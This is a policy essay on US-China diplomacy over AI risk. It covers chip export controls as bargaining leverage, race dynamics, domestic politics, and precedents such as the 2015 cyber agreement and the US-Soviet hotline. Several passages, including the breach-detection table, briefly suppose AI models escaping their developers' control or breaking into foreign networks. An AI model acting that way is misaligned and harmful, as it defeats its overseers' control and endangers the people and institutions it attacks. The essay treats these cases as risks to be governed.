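The Trump administration has already bargained with chip controls. In July 2025 Lutnick said that the return of the H20 was part of a deal on rare-earth magnets, and Bessent described the H20 controls as a negotiating chip. The administration also allowed H200 exports after trade negotiations. In these cases Washington obtained minerals, money or calmer trade relations, but nothing on AI safety. The Biden administration reportedly turned down a "chips for safety" deal in 2024, and Greer ruled out such a deal in New York by excluding the controls.

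Some Americans would never trade export controls for promises, and McGuire's doubts about unverifiable promises support their position. Once delivered, chips keep working whatever Beijing does later. Such a trade would also reward Beijing for safeguards that protect people in China. But refusing to trade the controls leaves Washington with little to offer for major concessions from China, such as withholding the weights of a dangerous model.

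Others might trade limited relief from the controls for steps that Washington can verify. The H200 rule includes measurable licence conditions on quantity and laboratory testing, and American officials could in principle add safety conditions. But if Washington offers relief in exchange for safeguards, Beijing has a reason to hold back those it would have introduced anyway. American companies that want to sell more chips would also have a reason to exaggerate the value of Chinese safety measures.

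MacCarthy and Schonander prefer to keep chip controls separate from talks on AI risk. The New York talks support this approach, because the two sides agreed on the outline of an incident channel without settling anything about chips. But separation depends on both governments respecting it, and Beijing may be less willing to do so when Washington issues a new rule in the week of a summit. Washington could at least avoid such timing or warn China beforehand.

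It seems best to keep chip export controls out of talks on warnings and exchanges of test methods, since both governments benefit from these even without a concession on chips. Loosening the controls is worth considering only in return for something China would otherwise refuse.

### A hypothetical exchange: 100,000 chips for testing

Suppose Washington guaranteed licences for another 100,000 H200s over two years, and Beijing agreed to admit them. In return, Beijing would require the companies that received the chips to test, before release, whether each new frontier model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons once a user had removed its refusals. CAISI would receive a summary of the results 30 days before anyone could download the model.

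China would gain enough computing power for a company using all 100,000 chips together to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about a month. Chinese companies would also have some protection against the members of Congress who want stricter controls and have been encouraged by a scandal over alleged chip smuggling at Nvidia, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

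The United States would gain 30 days to repair the flaws that a new model could exploit, before criminals had the model. It would also earn money from the chip sales. But the chips would make Chinese models more capable. If a test revealed a dangerous ability and the company published the weights anyway, the United States would have helped to build the model and received only a month's notice.

| | American contribution | Chinese contribution |
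|---|---|---|
| What it is | 100,000 chips | Test results for each new model |
| How long it is useful | Several years after delivery | Mainly until the next model appears |
| What the giver can take back | Licences for chips not yet delivered | Future tests, but not results already sent |
| How the receiver can check it | Count the chips and measure their performance | Repeat the tests on open models after release |

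The order of delivery matters because either side could stop once it had what it wanted. If all the chips arrived in the first month and China ended the tests after six months, the United States would have received a quarter of the promised testing. American companies could then refuse to repair the chips or update their software, but the chips would still work for some time.

If China had to test for two years before receiving anything, it would bear the risk instead. A new president or an angry Congress could block the licences after Chinese companies had already delayed their models and shown a rival what those models can do. Beijing has good reason to worry, since the same administration stopped sales of the H20 and allowed them again within three months.

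Releasing the chips in instalments would reduce the problem. The United States could release 12,500 chips every three months, after CAISI had received that quarter's test results. Neither side could then lose much more than one instalment by trusting the other. China would have little reason to continue after the eighth delivery unless the two governments were negotiating a renewal. Washington would have less reason to renew if Chinese chips had caught up with the H200 by then.

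Checking would work better for open models than for closed ones. CAISI could download a newly published model and repeat the tests. If it found a dangerous ability that the company had hidden, it would be too late to protect anyone from that model but not too late to stop the next shipment of chips. If a Chinese company offered a model only through its own servers, American testers could not remove the model's refusals and would have to rely largely on the company's results.

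Rented computing power might suit this kind of exchange better than chips. Washington could let Chinese companies that test their models rent more capacity in, say, Malaysia than the November rule normally allows. If the tests stopped, the data centre could cut off access the same day, so the United States would no longer be trading a permanent concession for a temporary one. Beijing might refuse for the same reason. It is keeping hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong partly to avoid depending on American technology, and renting chips would make its companies even more dependent.

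## Race narratives and domestic politics

Washington would find it easier to offer China chips in exchange for safety tests if fewer American politicians believed that the two countries were in a race. If the first country to build a superintelligent system could dominate the other permanently, even a short delay might determine which country dominates. A negotiator who believes this can offer a hotline, which slows neither country down, but can't offer to hold back a model.

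### When talking helps

The table shows how well one country does in each situation, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The numbers are illustrative, and the same ones apply to its rival.

| What happens | If racing is always better | If shared restraint is best |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| This country holds back alone | 1 | 1 |

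In the middle column, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held back. Promises can't solve this, because each country would gain by breaking its promise as soon as it believed the other's. Negotiators would have to change the payoffs. If each country could quickly detect a secret training run and respond with its own, racing alone would bring only a brief lead. The payoff for racing alone might then fall from 4 to 2.5, less than the 3 each country gets when both hold back.

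In the right-hand column, a country prefers to hold back if its rival does, but still prefers to race if its rival races. Both may end up racing only because each expects the other to. Talks can help here even if they change none of the numbers, because each side will hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too.

Whether a government would rather race or pause when its rival pauses depends partly on how dangerous it thinks AI is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either race to superintelligence or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe for both. If the rivals are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and both have a fairly good idea of what superintelligence requires, then both states in the model race unless a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would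 be good. Above that level, each would rather pause if the other did. A state would pause alone only if the catastrophe were about nine times as bad. If winning brought a 30 per cent smaller advantage, the lower threshold would fall from 1.6 to about 0.8.

These thresholds are not forecasts. The 15 per cent is a rough figure based on surveys of experts, and the model treats each state as a single person making one decision. But human extinction would surely be more than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good, so a leader who accepted the 15 per cent should want to pause if the rival did. Leaders who keep racing may think the danger is much smaller or may not trust each other to stop. Talks could help with both problems, since shared test results and accident reports would give both governments the same evidence of danger.

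The model also includes a case in which the leading country pauses out of caution and the country behind races to overtake it. American opponents of a pause fear this outcome most.

### A race to what?

American politicians often describe the goal of the AI race as human-level AI (AGI) or something beyond it. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, and Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

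Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is in the same race. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they argue that a government determined to reach superintelligence first would be unlikely to sell H200 chips to its rival. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a stronger claim, that the race to AGI is mainly among American companies.

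Some of those companies gain from exaggerating the Chinese threat, but many officials seem to believe in it. The same work quotes two Axios journalists who recalled that, in private, Biden's senior officials judged every move by whether it would stop China from getting ahead. This belief need not imply a race to superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) found that most American politicians wanted a general technological lead over China, which a country can pursue without trying to build superintelligence.

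Chinese policy gives more weight to using AI throughout the economy. The government's "AI Plus" programme promotes it in factories, schools, hospitals and laboratories, and the latest five-year plan makes robots and other physical uses of AI a target industry. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials as focused on wide domestic use that they can monitor and steer. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) argues that Beijing also seeks dominance abroad through cheap models that other countries adopt.

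*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's argument that the great powers that rose during past technological revolutions were those that spread a technology widely, not necessarily those that invented it. If so, China might gain more power than the United States without ever having the best model. People who expect AGI to transform the economy quickly reply that AGI could overcome the obstacles to its own adoption, which steam engines and computers could not.

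Specialists disagree about how much Chinese leaders want AGI. In September 2025 The Wire China reported that most influential policy advisers doubted it was imminent and that the leadership had not made it a national target. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, also from 2025, takes the opposite view. Part of its evidence is a 2018 speech by Xi, which it interprets as assuming AGI ambitions. The speech is weak evidence for this because it was about AI in general and did not use the term.

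Even when Chinese leaders use the term AGI, its meaning can be unclear. In 2023 the Politburo endorsed developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. One side of a debate in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* treats the endorsement as proof of serious AGI ambitions. The five-year plan of March 2026 is clearer because it mentions general-purpose models separately and calls for exploring paths to AGI. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, still considers Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced. The plan's executive summary does not mention AGI, and many leading Chinese scientists expect to reach it through robots that learn from the physical world, which would be slower than American companies' approach of automating their own research.

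Chinese laboratories may nevertheless be doing much the same work as American ones under another name. The company MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. A state-backed institute in Shanghai reported that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. According to Qian, neither described this work as self-improving AI.

By November, Chinese laboratories were speaking more openly. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) writes that Z.ai wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence.

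The view that China isn't racing was therefore better supported in 2025 than it is now. Beijing's plans still favour adoption, but Chinese companies are only months behind American ones and are automating parts of their research, so they could take the lead even if their government had no such goal. Rendall and colleagues add that American talk of a race could persuade Beijing to join one. If Chinese leaders still place little value on superintelligence, they would give up relatively little by accepting a mutual limit on it, and American beliefs would be the larger obstacle to an agreement.

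### Congress, the cabinet and the companies

Trump would have to defend any agreement before a Congress in which both parties distrust China. On 20 November, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China announced the report in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

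The investigation began in April with document requests and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

In the House Homeland Security Committee's report (2026), the chairmen compare Chinese AI models to telephone equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. They accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models, and write that Beijing "is using stolen intelligence to close the gap". They also cite a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Their recommendations include building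 American alternatives, tracking where companies use Chinese models, punishing illicit copying and working with allies.

The chairmen share Bessent's worry about dangerous open models but treat it mainly as a reason to depend less on China. That makes it harder for Bessent to present Chinese companies as possible partners in safety testing. In September Congress also advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

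Democrats will control the next Congress. Global Times' *Democrats win control of US Congress* (2026) projects that they will hold at least 245 House seats and 54 Senate seats after the November elections. CGTN's *Midterm power shift sets up new policy battles in US Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats have signalled they will fight the administration over AI regulation and tariffs. They are not obviously softer on China, since members of both parties criticised the administration for allowing more chip sales.

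That criticism grew after a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought more than $4 billion of Nvidia chips. Some American intelligence officials suspect that its chief executive works for China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denies this. On 13 November Bessent complained on television that the Treasury, State and Defense departments had for months wanted to restrict the company. "Commerce has the pen," he said. Catalini and Rugaber, in *Nvidia Scandal Sparks Trump Cabinet Split*, call his remarks an unusually public rebuke of a fellow cabinet member.

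Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed ten days later, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due to testify to a Senate committee on 17 December (Cameron, 2026, *Nvidia Scandal Puts Trump Allies at Odds Ahead of Lutnick Testimony*). Bessent has since played down the quarrel, telling CNBC that officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions", AsiaOne reported. The quarrel still matters for the talks because Bessent leads them, while Lutnick's department employs the government's model testers. Bessent would also find it awkward to offer Beijing relief on chips after calling for tougher action against Megaspeed.

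American AI companies have often used China as an argument against regulation. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) cite OpenAI's claim that copyright restrictions would hurt the United States in the race. They also note that OpenAI head Sam Altman and Anthropic head Dario Amodei wanted democratic countries to develop AGI before authoritarian ones.

By July 2026, more than 1,200 AI company employees, including Amodei and senior executives at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", Semafor reported. They asked for technical and governance tools to "buy time to address emerging risks". *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives a later total of 1,386 signatories.

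The petition weakened the argument that safety rules only help China, since some of the people who were supposed to win the race wanted to slow it down. But others still made the argument. The same month, Swanson (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, that two powerful new Chinese models should jolt Americans out of their "fashionable AI fears". An agreement that slowed both countries would answer this objection, but one that covered only warnings would not.

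Public opinion gives politicians some room to support limits on AI. Roussel and colleagues report that in a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for such a ban and employs two of the paper's authors, but an independent Reuters/Ipsos poll in 2023 found that 61 per cent thought AI threatened humanity. Neither result shows how many people would accept limits if they thought China might cheat.

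### Constraints in Beijing

Parts of the Chinese state have reasons to resist cooperation, although Xi does not have to win over an opposition party. For security reasons, Chinese authorities have told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, according to a Reuters report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. A counter-espionage law revised in 2023 covers documents and data related to national security, a category so broad that a researcher might hesitate to describe a laboratory accident to foreigners. The Megaspeed affair has probably made American officials equally wary of such contacts.

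Industrial policy is another constraint. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House Homeland Security Committee, so a company that withheld a model's weights for safety reasons could be working against official policy. However, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The restriction might be for commercial or security reasons, but it would also keep the models from many foreign criminals.

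Years of American restrictions have left Chinese officials and companies suspicious of requests for restraint. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in 2026, Chinese participants complained more about export controls and blacklists than about tariffs. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, the goodwill gesture they requested most was the removal of companies from the American blacklist, which they thought would be easy for Washington. They probably underestimate the political difficulty. Z.ai is on that list, and the House chairmen single out its latest model as a cyber threat, so removing the company would provoke opposition in Congress.

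Open disagreement is also riskier in China. Employees of Chinese laboratories are not publicly known to have issued a petition like "Pacing the Frontier". Qian describes researchers who justify work on AGI by linking it to official goals such as manufacturing and scientific research. A scientist worried about loss of control can similarly cite the warning about human survival published in the Communist Party's own journal, but criticising the government's AI strategy would be riskier. American negotiators therefore can't easily tell whether silence from Chinese laboratories reflects confidence or caution about speaking out.

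### How long a leaders' understanding can last

Trump can change his mind within days. On 21 May 2026 he called off the signing of an AI executive order hours before the ceremony because he feared it would weaken the American lead over China, Fortune (2026) reported. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before any foreign national used its most advanced models, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). When Axios (2026) asked Trump days later whether he considered the company a security threat, he answered, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe."

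According to jacquesthibs, he said the day after the Shenzhen summit that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". Given these reversals, a Chinese official would be unwise to delay a model because of that remark.

Even a steadier president can't bind the next one. In 2018, Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal, which Barack Obama had made without seeking Senate approval as a treaty. Trump's current term ends in January 2029, while Xi has no term limit. Xi may therefore be in office longer to keep a promise, though he could also drop it with less public explanation.

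Congress doesn't have to approve the incident channel or the reported understanding on military AI, but it can obstruct both. Since 2011 it has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China without special clearance. It could place the same restriction on the government's model testers, which would stop the exchange of test methods even if both presidents wanted it. Hearings could be a milder obstacle. Cameron reported that Republican senator John Kennedy wants Congress to question Bessent, Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio about the Nvidia affair, and expects Democrats to do so next year. Bessent would then have to negotiate with Beijing while publicly defending his record on China.

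The incident channel is more likely to last than a promise to slow down, because it requires little of either country and doesn't reduce any company's sales. The new Congress could strengthen it by requiring AI companies to report serious accidents to the federal government. That requirement would remain in force after Trump left office unless a later Congress repealed it.

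## The 2015 cyber agreement as a precedent

Xi had made an informal promise about technology to an American president before. In September 2015, he and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. Although they signed no treaty, Chinese intrusions into American companies fell steeply around that time and stayed low for a year or two, until American officials reported a revival.

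### How the two presidents came to agree

The United States hacks other states for military and political secrets and accepts that they do the same, but it objects when a state steals a company's designs to help that company's competitors. It accused Chinese state-sponsored hackers of taking hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of such material, according to Burke's *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (2021). In February 2013 the security company Mandiant blamed a unit of the Chinese army for years of theft from companies. The two governments began formal talks on cyber issues that year, but China broke them off in 2014 over an American indictment, according to RAND, a research organisation.

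The 19 May 2014 indictment charged five Chinese officers with stealing trade secrets for Chinese companies. The United States had never before charged a foreign government's personnel with this kind of hacking. The officers were in China and unlikely to stand trial, but the charges showed Beijing how closely American investigators could follow its hackers.

The theft of American personnel records added to the pressure. In the summer of 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps files on federal employees, disclosed that intruders had taken the background-check records of about 21.5 million people. These records can include a person's debts, foreign contacts and psychiatric treatment, so a foreign intelligence service could use them to recruit or expose American officials. The director of national intelligence called China the leading suspect. The Chinese government later said criminals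 were responsible.

Meanwhile, on 1 April 2015, Obama had signed an order that let the government freeze the property of people and companies involved in serious hacking, including the theft of trade secrets. By late August, newspapers reported that officials were drawing up sanctions against Chinese companies. On 16 September, days before Xi's state visit, Obama called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Officials later said they had come very close to imposing the sanctions before Xi arrived.

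Xi had already sent a special envoy to Washington, Meng Jianzhu, who ran the Communist Party commission that oversees the police and courts. Meng met senior American officials from 9 to 12 September, according to a White House statement quoted by the national security blog emptywheel (2015). The talks prepared the agreement the presidents announced on 25 September. Around the same time, Chinese police arrested several hackers at the US government's request.

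### What they promised

The central commitment was that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies a competitive advantage, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015). The same wording appears in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). The Chinese list's trade section also has a broader version that isn't limited to hacking.

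The two governments agreed on four other things:

- Each would respond promptly when the other asked for information or help with malicious cyber activity. It would also cooperate with requests to investigate cybercrime and collect evidence, and report the results where appropriate.
- Ministers would hold a dialogue on cybercrime by the end of 2015 and then twice a year. The secretary of homeland security and the attorney general would lead for the United States. A Chinese official of ministerial rank would lead a team that included the police and intelligence ministries.
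- A hotline would let officials escalate problems that arose over requests for help.
- Senior experts would discuss wider rules for how states should behave in cyberspace.

These arrangements were much more specific than those for the AI dialogue of September 2026. The ministers were also supposed to review how quickly and how well each side had answered the other's requests.

The presidents' promise did not cover spying for national security, so it would not have forbidden the theft of the personnel records, the most notorious breach of that year. The presidents also did not explain where commercial theft ended and spying for national security began. Burke nevertheless considers the promise a breakthrough, because no Chinese leader had previously accepted the American distinction between the two. Xi did not have to admit to any past theft. CrowdStrike's *U.S. - China Cyber Agreement* noted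 that two days before the announcement he had denied that his government stole commercial secrets "in any form". In November 2015 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, adopted almost the same sentence.

### What happened to the intrusions

The agreement's first public test came within a month, when CrowdStrike, a security company, reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had since tried to enter the networks of five American technology companies and two drug companies. *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact* (Menn, 2015) reports that the attempts began on 26 September, the day after the announcement, and that CrowdStrike's software blocked them. "We've seen no change in behavior," CrowdStrike's co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch said, according to PBS.

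The blog emptywheel objected that these attempts did not prove a breach of the agreement, even if CrowdStrike had identified the hackers correctly. The objection is reasonable, because CrowdStrike inferred a commercial motive from the choice of targets, and its software had stopped the hackers before anyone could see what they would take. Three weeks is also a short time for an order from Xi to reach every military unit and contractor.

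FireEye, the security company that had bought Mandiant, published the most detailed study nine months after the agreement. *Redline Drawn* (2016) covered 72 groups of hackers that FireEye believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. Using evidence from its investigations and from security products on its customers' computers, the company counted 262 successful intrusions into victims' networks from early 2013 to May 2016. Of these, 182 affected American organisations and the rest affected organisations in 25 other countries.

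FireEye recorded more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the presidents' agreement. A further drop shortly before Xi's visit may reflect an attempt to avoid embarrassing him.

Hacking continued after the agreement. Thirteen groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One collected data on navigation software at an American technology company, and three entered the networks of four companies that made semiconductors or the chemicals used in them. FireEye did not see anyone take data from the semiconductor companies.

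The study could count only the intrusions FireEye detected, mostly among its own customers. Victims also often take months to notice a hacker, so a figure for May published in June was almost certainly too low. Neither limitation is likely to account for a decline that had lasted two years, but the final drop may look steeper than it was.

Security executives and government advisers told Reuters, in *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S.* (2016), that China seemed to be keeping its promise. But some of the hackers may have moved on to other countries. A researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky told Reuters that one group had apparently stopped attacking the American energy industry and turned to government and diplomatic targets in Russia and other former Soviet republics.

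The ministers met three times between December 2015 and December 2016, as planned. In 2017 the Trump administration replaced their dialogue with a broader one on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which was held only once.

Chinese hacking increased in the same period. CrowdStrike's *An End to "Smash-and-Grab" and a Move to More Targeted Approaches* reports more frequent Chinese operations during 2017. In the first half of 2018, China was the most active state in CrowdStrike's data. These figures cover every kind of spying, including kinds the agreement allowed, so they don't by themselves show that China had broken its promise.

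American agencies took most of 2018 to reach a common position. In the spring, the US Trade Representative's office alleged that China had violated the agreement. In July, the State Department would say only that it was "monitoring" China's commitment and might pursue more dialogue (Mitchell, 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). In November, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. But he told the same audience that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015, Reuters reported. According to Bloomberg, he said the deterioration had begun the previous year. In December, the Justice Department charged two more Chinese hackers, and its second-highest official said their activity broke China's commitment.

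Hackers linked to China still target American technology companies. By June 2026 CrowdStrike was attributing to them more than 58 per cent of targeted state-sponsored intrusions against technology companies, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026). People inside American companies also steal information, according to ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), and the 2015 ban on hacking didn't cover that kind of theft.

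### Why the intrusions fell

The decline began more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have started it. The agreement may have prolonged it, because Xi had now made a public promise and careless hackers could embarrass him by breaking it. Joyce's remark that attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015 is consistent with this, but nobody knows how many there would have been without the agreement.

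American pressure fits the timing of the early decline better. FireEye's count began to fall at about the time of the May 2014 indictment. The threat of sanctions came too late to explain that fall, but it probably explains why Xi sent Meng to Washington and why the two sides agreed on a text before the visit. FireEye also credits public exposure of Chinese hackers, including Mandiant's 2013 report. That is plausible, though FireEye sells such investigations and has an interest in believing they work.

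Xi's reform of the military is another strong candidate explanation for the decline in hacking. He was fighting corruption and bringing scattered cyber units under central control, so officers had less freedom to hack companies for private profit. Sanger's *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (2016) reports that American intelligence officials largely agreed with FireEye that the change was part of a wider effort by Xi. If so, Xi promised Obama something he was already doing for his own reasons. The reform could also explain why hacking later revived, because several of the hackers whom American prosecutors charged in 2018 worked with China's civilian intelligence ministry rather than the army.

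The Council on Foreign Relations raised the possibility that the apparent decline in hacking meant only that Beijing wanted its hackers to stop getting caught. Better concealment would look the same as restraint in FireEye's data. FireEye found that one group had replaced its tools after a report exposed them, and that some of the new ones were designed to avoid detection, but it saw no coordinated change of methods across the groups. American intelligence agencies, which have sources besides companies' networks, also believed that the hacking had declined.

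The most likely explanation is that military reform and American pressure reduced the hacking, and that the agreement helped keep it down while both leaders cared about it. Concealment probably made the decline look larger than it was.

### Whether AI commitments would meet the same conditions

Four conditions made the agreement possible and helped it work for a time: its ban was narrow, outsiders could detect breaches, the United States had a credible penalty ready, and both presidents paid attention.

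The ban covered only hacking to steal for a country's own companies. Washington gave up nothing by agreeing to it, since it said it didn't do this, and Beijing said the same. The 2024 nuclear statement similarly forbids something neither government wanted to do.

However, a ban that depends on the hacker's purpose is hard to apply to technology that both companies and armies use. FireEye often could not tell whether hackers wanted navigation technology for commercial or military reasons. Burke suggests that Chinese leaders may have seen stealing it as a matter of national security, which the promise did not cover. This problem would be worse with AI. If Chinese hackers copied the weights of an American frontier model, Beijing could say that its armed forces needed them, even if a Chinese company used them too. A rule against a particular act, such as publishing the weights of a model that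 had failed an agreed test, would be harder to evade.

The biggest difference between AI commitments and the 2015 agreement is that a breach of an AI commitment would be harder for outsiders to detect. Each theft of trade secrets had a victim, usually in another country, with a reason to pay someone to find the thief. Security companies could then publish evidence without exposing American intelligence sources, and critics could dispute it. Nobody outside a laboratory has comparable access to a training run or an internal test, and military software is even more secret.

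| Commitment | Who might notice a breach |
|---|---|
| Warn the other government when a model enters its country's networks | The victim and its security company |
| Warn the other government when a model escapes but stays within its own country | Probably only the developer, unless someone leaks the news |
| Withhold the weights of models that fail an agreed test (not yet agreed) | Anyone who downloads and tests the model |
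| Limit the size or purpose of a training run (not yet agreed) | The developer and its data centre, and perhaps foreign spies |
| Keep humans in control of nuclear or other military decisions | The armed forces concerned |

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* advises Washington to talk but sign nothing, because an AI research programme that complied with a treaty would look the same as one that broke it. That is largely true of research inside a laboratory, but it does not justify rejecting every agreement. Testers can examine a published model, and a model that breaks into a foreign bank leaves traces much as a human hacker does. Even good detection would not settle every dispute, since the American agencies disagreed about Chinese hacking for most of 2018.

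The threat of sanctions worked in 2015 partly because Beijing could avoid them by changing its behaviour. By 2018 Washington was imposing tariffs over a long list of complaints, including hacking, so Chinese leaders could no longer expect to avoid them by curbing hacking alone. American chip controls have the same drawback today, because they are already in force and Washington has not offered to lift them if China keeps a promise about AI safety. Washington could threaten further restrictions, but China could now respond by cutting off rare earths.

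In 2015, only Washington needed a way to penalize the other country, because it was the accuser. AI commitments would bind both countries, so Beijing would also need a way to penalize Washington if it concealed an accident.

This matters less for commitments that benefit the side keeping them, such as telling a nuclear power that an intrusion was an accident. The analyst Paul Triolo has proposed that the next phase of the dialogue define "red lines" on matters such as model theft and AI-enabled cyber operations. MacCarthy and Schonander, who oppose negotiating mutual limits on AI, consider this unrealistic. The 2015 agreement gives them some support, because Washington needed about two years of public accusations, criminal charges and threats to obtain one narrow ban. It also had far better evidence then than it would have about most AI research.

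Trump and Xi have given AI a good deal of attention, with three meetings in 2026. But Trump has left even "minimum guardrails" undefined, whereas Obama pressed a specific demand. Xi's choice of envoy also mattered in 2015. Meng oversaw the police, who could arrest hackers, while He Lifeng, China's lead negotiator on AI, cannot direct the armed forces.

Burke suggests that Xi may also have seen the 2015 promise as a personal one to Obama that expired when Trump took office. Xi could regard anything he has told Trump about AI the same way.

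## US–Soviet risk-reduction agreements as models

The 2015 agreement called for Beijing to give up a practice that had helped Chinese companies. Between 1963 and 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union made five agreements that called for smaller concessions. Both countries kept their weapons and continued to spy on each other, but they promised to give each other certain warnings and to follow certain rules at sea, so that neither would mistake an accident or a test for an attack.

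### The hotline and the accidents agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. Two months later, American diplomats proposed a direct line. The two governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (1963) in Geneva on 20 June 1963.

The line connected teleprinters, not telephones. Text travelled by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as backup. Each government had to keep its end running continuously and deliver any message promptly to its leader. The Americans used the line during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to explain what their fleet was doing in the Mediterranean. In October 2016 Obama used it to warn Vladimir Putin against disrupting the American election by hacking, according to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian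 and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*.

American diplomats had argued that nobody needed to list in advance the situations in which leaders might use the line. That approach suited two leaders who could judge what was urgent, but less so the AI incident channel, where a company or duty officer would have to decide whether an event was worth reporting.

The second agreement, signed in September 1971, dealt with nuclear accidents. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) traces the text to a shared worry about accidental war that emerged during arms talks. Each government promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use. It also had to tell the other immediately about three kinds of event, if they could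 lead to nuclear war:

- an accident or unexplained incident in which a nuclear weapon might detonate
- an unidentified object on its missile-warning systems
- signs that somebody was interfering with those systems.

Finally, it had to announce any missile test that would leave its territory in the other's direction.

Of the five agreements, this one is closest to the planned AI channel, which would deal with runaway models rather than stray weapons. It also lets either side ask the other for information about an unexplained nuclear incident. Bessent did not mention unexplained incidents when he described the AI channel in November.

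The agreement's weakness is that the government with the information decides whether the danger is serious enough to report. The duty to notify arguably applied to the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, which Stanislav Petrov dismissed. The Soviet government is not known to have told the US government, and the episode became public only in the 1990s.

### The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea

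In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other across the oceans. Captains bumped each other's ships, pilots flew low over them, and both navies practised mock attacks. Pedrozo (2012), a former US Navy lawyer, recounts in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* that in May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes of the American carrier *Essex* and then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew. The United States had proposed talks that March, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

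Naval officers did most of the negotiating, in two nine-day sessions that attracted little publicity, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. In the main dispute, the Soviets wanted ships and aircraft to keep a fixed minimum distance from each other, while the Americans wanted general rules of good conduct. The Soviets gave way on the understanding that the two sides could revisit the question, Moss writes in a 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute. The navies' representatives signed the agreement on 25 May 1972, during President Richard Nixon's visit to Moscow.

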